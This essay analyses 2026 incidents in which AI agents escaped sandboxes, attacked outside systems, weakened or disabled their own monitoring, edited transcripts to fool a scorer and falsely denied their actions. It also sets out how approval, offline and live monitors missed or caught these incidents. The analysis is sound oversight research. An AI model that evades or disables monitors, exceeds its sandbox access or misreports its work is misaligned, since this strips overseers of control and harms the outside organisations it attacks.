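After the incidents, Anthropic ran its existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three. The monitors were the approval classifier from its coding product, which checks each action before it happens, and the offline monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the approval classifier would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
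|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it |

The two monitors had different weaknesses, and together they would have flagged all three incidents, but three cases are too few to estimate how often the pair would catch others. The approval classifier did badly on the research model partly because it had instructions not to block ordinary hacking exercises, and this session looked like one.

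Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three sessions almost immediately, probably because the instructions for the exercise described an attack. But the classifiers flag legitimate hacking tests so often that Anthropic doesn't use them in that setting, which is where the incidents occurred.

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor treated this as true until Anthropic removed the reasoning. The company's staff had made a similar mistake. In July, they said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed the targets were simulated. In September, they withdrew this explanation and said they had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

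Anthropic changed its view after rerunning parts of the session with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the session to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

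That last experiment is another reason to run a second monitor that doesn't see the agent's reasoning. Such a monitor would help less in cases like the research model's session, where the actions and results alone did not reveal the harm.

Anthropic has since introduced live monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. They reliably catch the behaviour in these transcripts. But Anthropic built them after studying the incidents, so this result has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident.

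### The replay and the September alarm

In October, OpenAI ran the recorded Hugging Face activity through its rebuilt monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, the company believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents.

The most convincing part of the result is the timing. The attack took more than a day, so under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious work, staff would have had plenty of time to stop the breach, and even someone who checked the alerts once a day could have done so.

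The replay is much weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its reviews had become better at finding these kinds of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". A monitor that recognises a case its developers have studied may have learned only that case. In the Go experiments, a program trained to withstand one adversary still lost to a retrained version of that adversary.

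Suppose a rebuilt monitor is equally likely to be good, catching 90% of new kinds of escape, or poor, catching 30%. If its developers have worked on the July case in detail, either version will almost certainly pass a replay of it, so a pass leaves the chance that the monitor is good at about 50%. The good version is three times as likely to catch a new kind of escape in live use, so a live catch raises that chance from 50% to 75%.

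The July case was also unusually easy to detect. More than 50 agents had joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of detecting each agent, independently of the others, it would still have had a 92% chance of detecting at least one. A single agent working quietly would give a monitor far fewer opportunities.

Agents in a recording can't respond to being watched, either. The real agents worked hard to fool a scorer they thought would read their transcripts. If they had known about a monitor, they might have written less openly, as GPT-6 Astra did in tests that mentioned one.

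A replay also doesn't test the people who receive the alert. On June 27, a correct alert reached staff who understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. The replay doesn't show how many false alarms would have arrived the same night, or how a tired responder would have handled the alert it produced. Diario TI adds that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

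OpenAI has reported one incident that its monitoring caught during a training run. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, while the training was still running. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened their containment, and resumed training on October 1.

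This is better evidence because the monitor had to find the escape among ordinary training activity and a person had to respond to a real alert. But it is only one case, and it resembled the July escape that OpenAI had rebuilt the system to detect. If the monitor missed other escapes that month, OpenAI might not know about them. The model had already reached the internet when the alarm went off, so the outcome depended partly on how much it could do in 15 minutes.

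Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned after the summer's incidents that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding. The September alarm came close to real-time oversight, whereas the searches that found the Medicare and Claude incidents only uncovered harm that had already happened. In Anthropic's most serious case, a daily review of transcripts would have been too slow, because 15 outside systems installed a harmful package that Mythos 5 had published, even though the site hosting it removed it in less than an hour.

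### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring around them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation for this behaviour".

The October cases suggest that a model may act against its monitor without scheming, that is, without hiding its real aims until it can pursue them safely. The agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then reasoned that their ordinary instructions allowed them not to. Research on controlling AI often assumes that the adversary is a scheming model, but a developer with good evidence that a model isn't scheming may still need to keep it away from its monitor's controls.

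The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the agents' behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly. The company is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. One agent falsely denied what it had done. It may have lied deliberately, or it may have been careless, as agents often are when they report on their own work.

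A controlled experiment could help separate these explanations. Testers could give agents the same routine instruction many times. A safety monitor would be in the way in half the runs, and another component, equally irrelevant to the task, would be in the way in the other half. If the agents removed both equally often, they would probably be reading their instructions too broadly. If they removed the monitor much more often, monitoring itself would seem to be affecting their choices.

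The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented the agent's actions in some places. This was certainly deception, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer to pass a test, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they were trying to fool people. An agent can therefore attack a system that monitors it when its only aim is a good score.

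The accounts differ on how far this affected monitoring. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The outside finding still suggests that a monitor shouldn't rely on a transcript alone. The Indian Express also reports that an Asymmetric Security investigation found agents erasing or hiding records to obscure their hacking attempts.

An agent that weakens its monitor without planning to exploit the gap is less dangerous than a schemer, which would time its harmful actions for when the monitor was weak. Suppose agents weaken their monitoring in one job in 10,000 and do something seriously harmful in one job in 10,000. If the two are independent, they coincide in one job in 100 million. But they may well share a cause. For example, an agent that tries to remove every obstacle could remove both the monitor and the lock on the customer database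 in the same session.

Some defences against schemers do little here. The threat of shutdown won't deter an agent that thinks it has permission, and tests for hidden goals may find nothing because the agent may not have any. Keeping the monitor's settings where the agent can't change them is more useful, as is treating a monitor's silence as a warning. A developer could have each monitor send its job a regular signal and stop any job whose signal disappears, whatever the reason.

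An innocent mistake would also trigger such a signal. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

### Where monitoring failed

The table sorts the failures by the point at which monitoring broke down. Hugging Face appears more than once because several things went wrong.

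| Failure | Examples | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not watched | The Hugging Face tests; Claude's hacking exercises; probably the Medicare test | Compare the list of sessions that ran with the list that a monitor read |
| Watched but not flagged | The long-running model's series of acceptable-looking steps; Mythos 5, when Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the transcript | Read whole sessions, and judge the evidence separately from the agent's reasoning |
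| Flagged in time, but staff let the work continue | The June 27 alert before Hugging Face | Pause the work unless staff can show that the alarm is false |
| Flagged too late | The July 19 alert, six days after the breach ended | Monitor live and pause automatically |
| Monitor weakened | The coding agents in October | Keep the monitor's settings out of the agents' reach |

Most of the incidents that harmed outsiders are in the first row, so developers could probably have prevented more harm in 2026 by connecting the monitors they already had than by building more accurate ones. This will change as coverage improves, because more of the remaining misbehaviour will be in activity that monitors check but fail to flag.

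METR has described similar weaknesses in a monitor that reviews each action before it happens. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection. A human reviewer may also wrongly clear it. The June 27 decision resembles this last failure, and a better detector would not have changed it.

Arora's examples of what monitors miss include an agent that edits its own logs and one that uses a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. The Hugging Face agents did the latter by exchanging messages through a service meant for installing software. Arora also says that none of these agents looked suspicious individually, which seems too strong, at least for a monitor that examines actions closely. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on a set of the recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in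 each one.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests having language models continuously read network logs for connections that people would miss. But he told IT Brew, in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, that AI isn't the whole solution. Hugging Face had used AI to detect the attack and knew about it before OpenAI did.

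Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible. Arora warns that when agents act across several organisations, no single company can see everything they do. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after detecting that they had been stolen. The companies investigated separate parts of the same incident until they compared their findings.
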